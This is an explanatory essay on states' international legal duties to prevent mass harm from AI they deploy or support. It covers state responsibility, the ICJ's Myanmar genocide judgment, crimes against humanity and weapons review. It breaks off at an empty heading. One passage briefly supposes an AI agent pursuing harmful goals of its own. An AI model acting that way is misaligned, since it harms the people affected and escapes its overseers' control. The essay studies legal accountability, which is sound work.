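# International Legal Duties to Prevent Catastrophic Harm from State Use of AI

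## How a state comes to answer for harm under international law

International law binds states in their dealings with one another and, in some fields, in their treatment of people. Under the doctrine of state responsibility, a state that breaks one of these rules must stop and repair the injury. The doctrine applies to harm that a state does with artificial intelligence (AI) just as it applies to shelling or a poisoned river, although the people who drafted the main texts did not have AI in mind. Whether a state must prevent mass death from AI that it runs or backs, and punish those behind it, therefore depends mostly on how general rules apply to new facts.

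### Where the rules come from

Most obligations come from treaties or from custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Custom is a practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it, and it binds states generally, without their signature. The International Court of Justice's *The Court at a Glance* (2023) also lists general principles of law, with earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars as aids.

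That court, the ICJ, sits in The Hague and is the principal court of the United Nations (UN). The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its 15 judges to nine-year terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). The judges decide disputes between states and give advisory opinions to UN bodies that request them. Only states can be parties to a dispute, and only where they have accepted the court's jurisdiction, so a survivor cannot sue there and nobody can sue an AI company. A judgment binds only the parties to that case. Its reasoning can still persuade later judges, as Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* points out, so cases that do not involve AI matter greatly to this subject.

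The International Law Commission is a UN body of legal experts that writes down and develops international law. It completed the Articles on State Responsibility in 2001 and published them with a long commentary as *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries*. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and scholars treat most of them as customary law. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin treats them as the authoritative statement of the law and uses them to work out how a state answers for its military's AI.

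The Commission distinguished primary rules, which set out what a state must or must not do, from secondary rules, which determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what it then owes. The Articles contain only secondary rules, so a claimant who argues that a use of AI is unlawful must find the duty elsewhere.

The Articles on State Responsibility apply to every international duty, whatever its origin or subject. The International Law Commission recognizes that even a state's own promise can create such a duty, as when France undertook to end its atmospheric nuclear tests and was bound by that undertaking. A government that publicly promised to keep AI out of a particular weapon might also be bound, though judges would examine closely whether it meant to take on a legal obligation.

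The commentary also cites the *Oil Platforms* case, in which Iran relied on a 1955 treaty of friendship and commerce after an armed attack. The United States objected that armed force could not breach such a treaty. The ICJ disagreed in 1996, holding that an act incompatible with the treaty was unlawful whatever the means. This reasoning seems to apply equally if the means is an AI system, though a claimant would still have to show that the particular duty covers the facts.

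### The two elements of a wrongful act

Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that the state has at the time. Attribution means treating what people did, or failed to do, as the state's own act. The commentary notes that a state cannot act by itself, so every act of a state involves some person or group. A state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not match what the obligation required.

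Whether an act is attributable to a state and whether it breaches the state's obligations are separate questions, though an ordinary statement such as "the army bombed the hospital" covers both. An air force that destroys a lawful military target acts for its state without any breach. If a militia outside the state's control massacres a village, the massacre is criminal but is not the state's act. A claim against the state based only on the massacre will therefore fail, but one based on what the state's own officials did about the militia may succeed.

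In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for an omission after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania knew, or must have known, that the mines were there and gave no warning, so the court did not need to decide who had laid them. Mines resemble autonomous weapons in that nobody chooses the victim at the moment they go off. In the Tehran hostages case of 1980, the court likewise based Iran's responsibility on its authorities' failure to take steps that the situation plainly called for. The International Law Commission observes that claims based on omissions are at least as numerous as claims based on positive acts. This matters for AI because much of what could go wrong would consist of someone failing to test, supervise or switch off a system.

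Article 2 does not generally require an intention to harm or actual damage, though the particular primary rule may require either. Genocide, for instance, requires the aim of destroying a group. But a state breaches a treaty duty to enact a uniform law simply by not enacting it, and no other party has to show a loss. The defence that an AI system malfunctioned and the state did not intend the result may therefore defeat a charge of genocide without affecting other claims. A government also cannot rely on its own legislation having allowed the deployment, because under Article 3 international law alone determines whether the act was wrongful.

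### Committing, preventing and punishing

A state may owe a duty not to cause a harm, a duty to prevent others from causing it, and a duty to punish those who did. All three were at issue in a recent case that The Gambia brought against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice. The case concerned the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Rakhine State, where Myanmar's security forces carried out "clearance operations" in 2017. The court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 Rohingya died. Its judgment of 19 November, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2026), addresses committing, preventing and punishing genocide in separate parts, and Myanmar lost on each for different conduct.

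The judges held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide through the killings and other acts of its own forces. Myanmar was also responsible for failing to prevent the acts of non-Rohingya civilians who worked alongside the security forces, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), an alert by a law firm. It then fell short of its duty to punish, because its commissions of inquiry, military processes and handful of prosecutions did not amount to a prompt, independent and effective investigation. The judges rejected The Gambia's claim that Myanmar had publicly incited private individuals to genocide, as the Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports.

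In 2007, the International Court of Justice found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995, killing over 7,000 men. The Court did not attribute the killings to Serbia but, as Akin recalls, held it responsible for failing to prevent them and for failing to co-operate with the international criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in punishing the killers. If the judges had treated the duty to prevent genocide as merely part of the duty not to commit it, Serbia would have been responsible only for failing to co-operate with the tribunal.

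If the army in the Myanmar case had used a program to pick out members of a minority, and then killed them because they belonged to it, the charge would be committing genocide. If an allied militia had instead run the program on servers the government could disconnect, the issue would be the government's own failure to act, and a court might never need to decide whether the militia's killings were attributable to the state. A ministry that later wiped the logs and closed the case would raise a separate problem under the duty to punish, regardless of who did the killing.

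A finding against a state does not convict any individual, and the Myanmar judgment, as the Mail & Guardian notes, leaves the guilt of individual commanders undecided. A state can also be responsible for genocide when no court has convicted an individual of it, as the International Court of Justice ruled in 2007. This could be useful where fault is spread among programmers, testers and officers, and a prosecutor cannot attribute the crime to any one of them. Boutin treats state and individual responsibility as operating side by side.

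### Due diligence, or how hard a state must try

A duty to prevent cannot sensibly be a guarantee, because no government controls everyone. Lawyers distinguish obligations of result, which require a state to bring about a given outcome, from obligations of conduct, which require it to make a proper effort. The duty to enact a uniform law is an obligation of result. Duties to prevent are usually obligations of conduct. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the state must take "all reasonable or necessary measures" to prevent an event, but it does not guarantee that the event will not happen.

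The effort required of a state is called due diligence. In the Serbian case, the ICJ described this as using all means reasonably available, and held that a state becomes responsible when it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that might have helped. A government that meets this standard has not breached its duty, even if it fails to prevent many deaths. What the standard requires varies with the facts. According to Akin's summary of the Myanmar judgment, the duty begins once a state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious risk of genocide, and its extent depends partly on the state's capacity to influence the people concerned. Serbia had considerable influence because its money and military supplies kept the Bosnian Serb authorities going. A government that hosts the data centres on which a dangerous AI system runs has comparable leverage, and a court would probably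 expect more of it than of a state without such leverage.

The line between duties of conduct and duties of result is not always firm. In *Colozza*, Italian judges had sentenced a man to six years in prison after a trial he did not know about. The European Court of Human Rights classed the duty to give him a fair hearing as one of result, but then examined what more Italy could have done, as one would expect under a duty of conduct. An adviser would be unwise to rest a whole case on the classification.

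Timing is a harder problem, because under Article 14(3) a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. This rule works tolerably well for factory smoke drifting over a border, but it is of little use for a harm that could kill most of the people entitled to complain about it. The law on genocide may be relaxing the requirement. In 2007 the ICJ required proof that genocide had taken place before it would find a failure to prevent it, but Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the Myanmar judgment as recognising that a serious risk may be enough. Nobody yet knows whether judges would extend this to other duties of prevention. Boutin argues that a state can incur responsibility while it is still developing or buying a system, if it fails to ensure that the design complies with the state's obligations.

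### Which harms and which machines

"Catastrophic harm" here means death or destruction on a mass scale, from thousands of deaths up to human extinction. It is a working description with no legal force of its own. Srebrenica and the Rohingya killings are both at the lower end of this range. They were genocide because of the intent behind them, so even a far deadlier accident would not be genocide.

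A state deploys AI when its armed forces, police, intelligence services or ministries use an AI system, whoever built it. A state supports AI when it supplies another state or a private group with something an AI system needs, such as money, models, chips, computing power or data. A state can do both at the same time.

The systems differ in when a human makes the decision. Boutin adopts the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". Activation is the last human choice, so a legal inquiry concentrates on what the commander knew at that moment about the weapon and the place, and on earlier testing of the weapon.

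A decision-support system only proposes actions, which a person must approve. Boutin doubts that this preserves the human role in practice, because the machine handles more data in a split second than anyone could read. Operators therefore lack a genuine capacity to evaluate its proposals and tend to follow them, a tendency known as automation bias. The strength of this bias presumably depends on how much time and training operators get, so a court would want to know how long each approval took and how often operators refused. Operators can also turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon in the field by switching off the approval step.

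A general AI agent is software that someone gives a goal and some tools, such as network access or the ability to run code, and that works out the steps itself. It need not be a weapon, and perhaps nobody chose a target or imagined that there would be one. A lawyer would have to examine the earlier human decisions about the agent's goal, permissions, supervision and means of shutdown.

All three kinds now rely largely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Boutin cites an experiment in which a program trained to tell wolves from huskies treated snow in the background as a defining feature. A ministry could see excellent test scores and still not know what its system responds to, and whether it should have known is a question of due diligence.

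### The questions in order

No treaty in force is devoted to catastrophic harm from states' use of AI. *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (Chesterman, 2021) sketches a hypothetical international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to enforce "red lines" against weaponised or uncontainable AI. The UN took up atomic weapons in its first resolution, in January 1946, but the IAEA was not established until 1957, after the Soviet Union had rejected an earlier plan for international control. A state that suffers catastrophic harm from another state's use of AI today has to rely on the general rules of international law, and its legal adviser would take the questions roughly in this order.

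1. *Which duty?* The adviser looks for a treaty or a customary rule that binds the state in question, and checks whether it is a duty not to commit, to prevent or to punish. The answer determines what the claimant has to prove later, including whether intent matters.
2. *Whose conduct?* The people who built, launched, supplied or ignored the system may have acted for the state or only near it.
3. *What was known?* For most duties to prevent, it is enough that the state should have known of the risk.
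4. *What caused the harm?* With an AI system, the chain may run through a training run, a procurement contract and an operator's click.
5. *Who must be punished?* Some duties require the state to investigate and prosecute individuals, and it can break them even if it had no part in the original harm.
6. *Which court?* Many advisers look at this one early, because a strong claim is worth little before judges whose jurisdiction the other state has never accepted.

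## The duty to prevent genocide and crimes against humanity

A claimant's adviser looking for a duty to invoke would probably start with the Genocide Convention of 1948. More than 150 states have joined it, it applies in peacetime as well as in war, and the ICJ has held two states responsible for failing to prevent genocide. No other rule on mass killing has a comparable record in that court. But the Convention covers only one kind of mass killing, and many of the AI disasters that people fear would be of a different kind.

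### Article I and the Srebrenica judgment

In Article I of the Genocide Convention, the parties "undertake to prevent and to punish" genocide. For almost sixty years it was unclear how much "prevent" required, because the article could be read as only an introduction to the later ones, which oblige states to pass laws and hold trials. The ICJ settled the question in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the Srebrenica case, by treating prevention as a separate obligation.

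The duty to prevent genocide arises once a state knows, or should know, of a serious risk that genocide will be committed. If the state has means that are likely to deter the suspected perpetrators, it must from then on use them as far as the circumstances permit. To measure a state's influence over those people, the judges looked at geographical distance and at the strength of the political and other links between them. They also recognised that a state may act only in ways that international law allows, so Article I does not in itself permit a state to invade a neighbour. The duty does extend beyond a state's borders, and Serbia breached it by failing to prevent a massacre in Bosnia.

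A state that did not use the means reasonably available to it cannot escape responsibility by proving that they would have failed. The court reasoned that several states, each doing what it could, might together have prevented a genocide that none of them could have prevented alone. This reasoning applies well to AI supply chains. If one country makes the chips, another trains the model and a third hosts the servers, each may be right that its own withdrawal would have changed little, but that is not a defence under the 2007 test.

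Slobodan Milošević and other leaders in Belgrade knew how deep the hatred in the Srebrenica area ran, and the danger of a massacre must have been clear to them, although the evidence did not show that anyone in Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men of Srebrenica. In 1993 the court had ordered Serbia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide, but Serbia could not point to anything it had done.

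The court rejected claims that Serbia had committed genocide, conspired to commit it, incited it or been complicit in it. The complicity claim failed because the judges were not satisfied that Serbia had supplied aid with full awareness of the plan. The duty to prevent depends on awareness of a serious risk, which is much easier to prove, so a state can breach it without knowing enough to be an accomplice. Opinio Juris' *ICJ* (2007) reports that Serbia did not have to pay compensation.

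### How the judges inferred intent in the Rohingya case

Nineteen years later, in The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the ICJ for the first time held a state responsible for committing genocide. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) sets out the facts the court accepted. About 815,000 Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State before August 2017, under laws and practices that restricted their citizenship, movement, marriages and births. On 25 August an armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, attacked at least 30 security outposts, and the army began its clearance operations the same day. Its forces killed civilians on a large scale, committed widespread sexual violence, attacked fleeing people and destroyed villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya crossed into Bangladesh. The military had also organised a co-ordinated network on Facebook that portrayed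 the Rohingya as a threat.

Article II of the Genocide Convention lists five acts: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing destructive conditions of life, preventing births and forcibly transferring children. These acts are genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part, "as such". Lawyers call this aim specific intent, to distinguish it from the ordinary intention behind each act. A soldier who means to kill someone has the ordinary intention but may lack the specific intent.

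The Gambia had no order or speech that stated the aim outright, so the judges had to infer it from conduct and context. They kept the strict test from their earlier cases, under which an intent to destroy the group must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. In the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they grouped the relevant facts under four heads:

- the general context, including discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement
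- selective targeting of Rohingya villages and victims, and the organised resettlement of other communities on the cleared land
- acts that struck at the foundations of the group, meaning sexual violence and attacks on children
- the systematic nature and the scale of the conduct.

Several of these facts are not themselves acts of genocide. Akin explains that displacement or discrimination counted only as evidence of the purpose of the killings and other listed acts. Yuval Shany, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University, says in The Times of Israel's *ICJ ruling on Myanmar presents new difficulties for Israel’s fight* that the court looked at this wider context more than in past cases, where it focused on patterns in military operations.

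According to Aceris Law, the court also held that destroying a group can involve more than the deaths of its individual members, but it kept this reading tied to the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention. Destroying a group's cultural heritage would not be enough by itself. Earlier judgments had insisted on physical or biological destruction. The Standard's *The Gambia versus Myanmar and the nature of genocidal intent to destroy* discusses a UN fact-finding mission's 2018 conclusion that soldiers used sexual violence partly to weaken the social cohesion of the Rohingya, which is not obviously the same as destroying the group physically.

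The Gambia proved killing, serious harm and measures to prevent births, but not the listed act of imposing destructive conditions of life. *Myanmar Genocide Ruling Challenges Israel's Defence of Its War in Gaza* (2026) reports that the evidence on food, movement and medical care did not show conditions that could, over time, kill a substantial part of the group. A claimant challenging software that rations food or medicine to a minority would likewise need evidence of how lethal the rations were likely to be.

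### A military aim does not exclude genocide

Myanmar argued that it was fighting an insurgency, and there had been real attacks. The court held that a state can intend to destroy a group while also pursuing a military or security aim. The legal scholar Mark Kersten observes in *What the ICJ’s ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) that genocidal violence almost always comes with other motives. Myanmar also pointed out that many Rohingya were still alive. The court answered that the intent can exist even if a state does not take every opportunity to destroy the group, and that the Convention sets no minimum number of victims.

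Compliance with the law of armed conflict is not a complete defence either. In Part II of EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic welcomes the court's clarification that a killing can be an act of genocide even if it is lawful under the rules of war. Whether the forces obeyed those rules may still be relevant to their intent. The clarification made little difference in Myanmar, because most of the victims were already in the army's power. It would matter much more in an air war run with targeting software, where military lawyers might have approved each strike.

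Six judges dissented from the finding of genocide: Vice-President Sebutinde, Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Nolte, and the ad hoc judge Kress. According to Milanovic's first reaction, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), they accused the majority of reciting the strict test and then applying it loosely, so that genocide becomes hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and persecution. They thought the evidence, even if all of it were proven, left other reasonable explanations, including expulsion and collective punishment. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, share the worry about blurred categories and doubt that the blurring will necessarily strengthen the Convention's protection.

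The objection has some force, because an army that only wants a people off its land will also burn villages and spread hatred. But it is harder to explain why such an army would attack families who were already leaving, and the majority relied partly on such attacks. Milanovic, in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), finds some truth in the dissenters' description of the majority's method but considers the approach legitimate on the whole. Three votes separated the two sides and the bench's membership changes, so an adviser could not promise a client that the next court would read similar evidence the same way.

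### Whether genocide has to happen first

The 2007 rule that a state breached the duty to prevent only if genocide took place was hard to reconcile with the idea of prevention. A government that ignored a serious risk did not breach the duty if no genocide followed, and nobody could hold it responsible while there was still time to act.

The Myanmar majority knowingly abandoned that rule, stating that responsibility for breaching the duty to prevent does not depend on a finding that genocide was committed. The Croatian outlet N1 quotes the passage in *Presuda ICY-a o obvezi sprječavanja genocida drastično mijenja međunarodno pravo*, which relays a Guardian report. Milanovic, on EJIL: Talk!, calls the change the judgment's one clear departure from precedent. The court's own words therefore support Pavlopoulos's reading.

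The reach of those words is less certain. They could mean only that a court may rule on prevention without first deciding whether a genocide took place, or they could cover a case in which everyone agrees that none did. Tom Dannenbaum, a professor at Stanford, told the Guardian that both are now possible. Eirik Bjorge of the University of Bristol makes the narrower claim that responsibility does not depend on a prior finding by the ICJ. A future respondent might add that the statement went further than the case required, because the judges found that genocide had occurred. This argument is not conclusive, since the finding of failure to prevent was about civilians who acted alongside the security forces, and the civilians' intent was a separate matter.

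Judge Tomka's reaction suggests that he, at least, understood the change in the wide sense. According to N1, he found the new interpretation baffling and called it a kind of revolution. He expected more states to sue just to obtain court orders, and he feared that the court would become politicised. He also thought that the heaviest burden would fall on powerful states, because they have the most influence over others. That description is accurate, but it was already true of the 2007 test.

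The new legal position will be difficult for governments that prefer to wait for a ruling. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said after the judgment that the United Kingdom had never made its own legal assessments ahead of the court. But a state that must act on a serious risk can hardly wait for judges to rule before assessing it. A ruling may take years, as in The Gambia's case, which was filed in 2019 and won in 2026.

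The change allows claims about AI harm that has not yet happened. Suppose a government is building a register that combines faces, addresses and phone records for every member of a minority, while its leaders call the minority vermin and its army tests armed drones that can search for people by face. Under the 2007 rule, an ally that supplied the register could not have breached this duty until a genocide had begun, but now it could be in breach before then. The risk must still be a risk of genocide, including a real prospect that someone will act with specific intent. A developer's own estimate that its model might one day kill everyone would not meet that condition. For harms other than genocide, a claimant still faces the general rule that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event occurs.

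### One system and three states

The test can be illustrated with a hypothetical program that ranks a province's residents for detention or attack, using their surnames, dialect, travel and contacts. One state's army runs the program, a second state supplied it, and a third has no part in it but is the army's main trading partner and diplomatic protector.

If an army uses the ranking to kill members of an ethnic group, its state faces the charge of committing genocide. The judges would look for intent in the people who chose the program's inputs, set its thresholds and acted on its output. According to Aceris Law, the Myanmar judgment counts a killing as intentional if the perpetrator knew that death was a likely consequence, so an officer who approves a list of names for attack would normally satisfy that element. Specific intent is harder to prove. A database field marked "ethnicity", or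 a surname list used in its place, would be strong evidence of selective targeting. A program also applies its criteria far more uniformly than soldiers would, which is relevant to whether the conduct was systematic.

A machine-learning system might also single out a community without anyone having chosen ethnicity as a criterion. It may have found that people who visit a certain kind of shrine resemble past insurgents, and so ranked a whole religious community as dangerous. The first deaths would then not show an intent to destroy the community. If analysts reported the pattern and commanders carried on for months, a court might begin to infer that intent, though knowingly continuing a campaign that falls more heavily on one community still falls short of intending to destroy it. The government would say that it was hunting insurgents, but after the Myanmar judgment that may not be a defence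 even if it is true.

The same state must also prevent genocide by people outside its forces. Myanmar failed to do this with the civilians who acted alongside its troops. A state would be in a similar position if its army let a friendly militia query its database, or left copies of the ranking behind when it withdrew.

Once the supplying state should know of a risk that the army will use the program for genocide, it must at least consider every means it has to influence the army. A supplier of AI may have more influence than Serbia had, because many systems depend on updates, licences and remote servers, and it may be able to disable a function within hours. A contractual promise to obey the law would probably not be enough if reports from the province suggested that the army was breaking it. Even if a private company made the sale, the government could generally have refused an export licence,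 and a court would ask why it did not.

Amnesty International applied similar reasoning after the judgment when it called on governments to stop transferring surveillance equipment, weapons and military assistance to Myanmar, according to Rediff's *ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of Rohingya genocide, orders compensation* (2026). The ICJ may soon have to consider the position of suppliers directly. AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026) reports that Nicaragua accuses Germany of facilitating genocide in Gaza through its support for Israel, and that Germany asked the judges in September to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. The support at issue includes arms exports. A supplier's complicity is a separate question, and establishing it requires a stricter standard of knowledge.

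Article I still applies to the trading partner, even though it neither built the program nor runs it. Longobardo (2025), in *The Monetary Gold Principle and States’ Obligations*, classes the duty among those that arise from a serious risk of atrocities by another state. How much the partner must do depends on its influence. It could warn the army's leaders in private, suspend trade, share intelligence with the people at risk or take the matter to the Security Council. A distant country with no embassy in the region and little trade might do enough by voting for a resolution. The law gives very little guidance for states between those two positions, and no court has yet held a state responsible for failing to prevent genocide where its only link was ordinary trade and diplomacy.

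### Better monitoring and what a state should know

In 1995 a government learned about a coming massacre from diplomats, journalists, peacekeepers and spies. Today it can also buy frequent satellite images, use software to detect burnt villages in them, and use language models to search public posts for calls to violence. The judges in the Myanmar case also used satellite imagery, but only as evidence of events several years earlier. Since states can now find out more, it seems natural to ask whether this also expands what they should normally have known.

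A state that already has tools to detect a risk of atrocities is probably expected to know what they show, because the test is what the state should normally have learned. A court would probably not accept a plea of ignorance from a ministry that ran automated searches over a region every night but never opened the results. The case is even stronger against a supplier that receives usage data from its own system. If that data shows ten thousand queries for a single ethnic surname in a week, the supplier should recognise the risk even without satellite imagery.

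It is more doubtful that a state must acquire such tools. The word "normally" suggests a standard based on ordinary practice, and no ICJ judgment has yet read Article I as requiring states to keep foreign populations under watch. If states are responsible only for what they know, they have a reason not to look, while a general duty to look would give them an argument for mass surveillance, which also produces the data needed for a system like the one described above. A reasonable middle course would be to expect a state to monitor the use of what it supplies and runs, and otherwise to judge it by the information it already collects.

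A forecasting model that flags forty countries a year as being at risk of genocide gives a state little knowledge of the risk in any one of them, so a court would want to see the model's record of accuracy before treating an alert as notice. If officials read an accurate alert and did nothing, it would be damaging evidence against the state, particularly if journalists were reporting the same thing. Better technology also increases what a state can do to prevent atrocities. A state that can see troops moving towards a village may be able to warn the people there, and a warning that takes little effort would easily count as a means reasonably available to it.

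### Where the duty stops

The most important limit on the duty to prevent genocide is specific intent, since Article II requires an aim to destroy the group. Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a holiday convoy for an armoured column and the error spreads through a network of such weapons, killing 20,000 people from one ethnic group because that group happens to live near the front. The state has not committed genocide, because nobody aimed to destroy the group. It has not breached the duty to prevent genocide either, unless it ignored a separate risk of a deliberate campaign. The result is the same if the government was reckless, or even if it expected many deaths and did not care whether the group survived.

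An AI agent with harmful goals of its own also fits the Genocide Convention poorly. Article IV provides for the punishment of persons, whether rulers, officials or private individuals, and the drafters had human beings in mind. No court has considered whether a program could hold specific intent. A claimant would be safer trying to show that a person had that intent and used the agent to carry it out.

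The second limit is the list of protected groups. States removed political groups from the draft Convention in 1948, so secret police who use AI to find and kill every supporter of an opposition party are not committing genocide. The Convention also does not protect groups that a program creates itself. Software that sorts people by predicted disloyalty, for example, produces a group with no language, customs or identity of its own. In the Myanmar case, the judges identified the Rohingya as an ethnic group by such features and by how Myanmar had treated them. The Convention would cover a group created by a program only if it overlapped with a protected group so closely that attacking one meant attacking the other.

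Humanity as a whole is not a protected group either, which matters for the most extreme risks from AI. The definition of genocide requires intent to destroy a protected group "as such", meaning that the perpetrator must target the group because it is that group. An intent to kill every human being would therefore be hard to treat as genocide, even though it arguably includes an intent to destroy every nation and religion. In 2007 the ICJ also held that a protected group must have positive characteristics of its own and cannot be defined by exclusion, for example as "non-Serbs". A category that includes everyone has no distinguishing characteristics. It would be strange for a court to hold that killing part of one people is genocide but killing all peoples is not. Some judges might try to avoid that result, but they would find little support in the text.

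### Crimes against humanity as the fallback

The ICJ can find that a state committed serious crimes without finding a breach of the Genocide Convention. In *Croatia v. Serbia*, as Akin recalls, the court found serious crimes on both sides but no specific intent, and dismissed both claims. The dissenters in the Myanmar case would have reached a similar result on the charge of committing genocide. They thought mass expulsion was a reasonable explanation for Myanmar's conduct. Mass expulsion is itself a crime against humanity, but the court had jurisdiction only over breaches of the Genocide Convention. According to *Genocide and armed conflict before the ICJ*, limits on jurisdiction are one reason so many wartime claims reach the court under that treaty.

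The usual definition of crimes against humanity comes from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court to try individuals. It covers acts such as murder, extermination, deportation, torture and persecution when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and the perpetrator knows of the attack. The attack need not be military, but it must involve repeated acts and further the policy of a state or an organisation. Unlike genocide, crimes against humanity do not require an intent to destroy a protected group.

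Much of what the Genocide Convention leaves out falls within this definition of crimes against humanity. Secret police who use AI to help kill opposition supporters commit murder and persecution on political grounds, and probably extermination if they kill enough people. A state or sect that deliberately used AI to design and release a lethal pathogen would clearly be attacking a civilian population, and a claimant would not have to prove that it intended to destroy a particular group. A targeting campaign against an ethnic minority would also qualify, even if the claimant could prove a policy of attacking civilians but not an intent to destroy the group.

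Accidents are not crimes against humanity, which require a policy to attack civilians. A policy to deploy a dangerous system quickly does not qualify, even if officials had warnings that civilians would die. Under the Elements of Crimes that accompany the Rome Statute, a state can exceptionally carry out a policy to attack civilians by deliberately failing to act, but only if the failure is consciously aimed at encouraging an attack. Inaction alone does not prove such a policy. A government that left a faulty autonomous weapon switched on to avoid admitting the fault would probably not meet that standard, but it might if it left the weapon on because it wanted the victims killed.

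The larger weakness is that no treaty in force obliges states to prevent crimes against humanity wherever they have influence, as Article I does for genocide, though states generally accept that customary law forbids them to commit these crimes. The International Law Commission tried to fill the gap with draft articles on crimes against humanity, completed in 2019. Draft article 2 largely repeats the definition in the Rome Statute. Under draft article 3, a state must not engage in acts that constitute these crimes and undertakes to prevent and punish them, in peace as well as in war.

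Draft article 4 requires a state to prevent crimes against humanity through effective legislative, administrative, judicial or other measures in any territory under its jurisdiction, and to co-operate with other states and international organisations. This seems narrower than the Srebrenica test, which applies wherever a state has influence. The difference would be small for a country that hosts the servers on which another government's killing depends, because it can act against them within its own territory. It would be considerable for the trading partner in the earlier example, whose influence lies entirely abroad and whose main obligation would be to co-operate. A state that supplies a program running on the buyer's own machines would fall between the two, because it controls exports from its territory but perhaps nothing after delivery.

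The draft articles are not yet binding. Governments debated them for five years in the legal committee of the UN General Assembly, and in December 2024 the Assembly agreed to hold a conference to turn them into a treaty. It scheduled preparatory meetings for January 2026 and for 2027, invited governments to propose amendments by the end of April 2026, and set the conference for three weeks in 2028 and three more in 2029. As of December 2026, the negotiations are still preparatory, and the wording of the article on prevention could change. Even if the conference finishes on schedule, each state will still have to decide whether to join the treaty.

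## Duties on weapons and attacks that use AI

Most rules on weapons and attacks apply regardless of why a state kills, so they cover many deaths that the Genocide Convention does not. Some apply when a state acquires a weapon, and others when it uses one. They come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, including Russia, China, the United Kingdom and France. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not, so they are bound only by those of its rules that are also customary international law.

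### Legal review of a new weapon

Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers, usually military lawyers working with engineers, check whether a specific ban applies, such as the one on blinding lasers. They also consider whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or be indiscriminate because its users could not aim it at a particular military target or limit its effects. They assess the weapon's normal or expected use and leave aside unlikely misuse.

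A state that skips the review breaches Article 36 even if the weapon is lawful and never kills anyone. A claimant could therefore complain before any harm occurs, which is rarely possible under a duty to prevent. But the Protocol does not require states to publish their reviews and sets up no body to check them, so an outsider would seldom know that a review was missing or careless.

The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Lawyers disagree about whether customary international law requires states outside the Protocol to do so. One argument for such a duty is that a state cannot obey the ban on indiscriminate weapons without finding out which of its weapons are indiscriminate. Türkiye resists extending the duty to these states. A United Nations transcript of talks in Geneva in September 2026 records its position that each state reviews weapons according to its own obligations.

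Article 36 plainly covers autonomous weapons, but its application to decision-support systems, which do not fire weapons themselves, is less clear. Such a system is arguably a means of warfare, since its output helps determine whom the forces attack. The international lawyer Aurel Sari shows how far this reasoning could extend in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In a network of sensors, analysis programs and launchers, the component that identifies the target may differ from one attack to the next. A December 2025 draft of the text under discussion in Geneva, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), counted only "functionally integrated" components as part of an autonomous weapon. The final version dropped that condition, so equipment that might contribute to an attack could now need a review. A sensible ministry would review all the components together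 wherever a program's output normally leads to an attack without an independent check.

Testing is harder for a learning system than for a shell, which behaves almost the same way every time. If a system could tell tanks from tractors in open desert, reviewers would still know little about how it would perform in a village at harvest time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants states to agree on testing requirements. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports testing in realistic and variable conditions, and a duty to ensure that a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets predictably and reliably enough. Article 36 sets no maximum error rate. Reviewers would at least need error rates for each kind of place and target, and evidence of what the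 system does when it encounters something unfamiliar.

An update can turn a reviewed weapon into a new one, but states have not agreed when this happens. The United States and France both name the review of modified systems as an unresolved issue in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. New training data for target recognition should require a new review, as should a move to different terrain or a different enemy, but a change to the screen layout should not. Switching off the approval step in a decision-support system also calls for a new review, even if the rest of the code stays the same. A system that keeps learning in the field is the hardest case, because commanders would be using a version that no reviewer had seen. The cautious solution is to freeze the model and release each new version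 only after fresh tests.

### Distinction and proportionality

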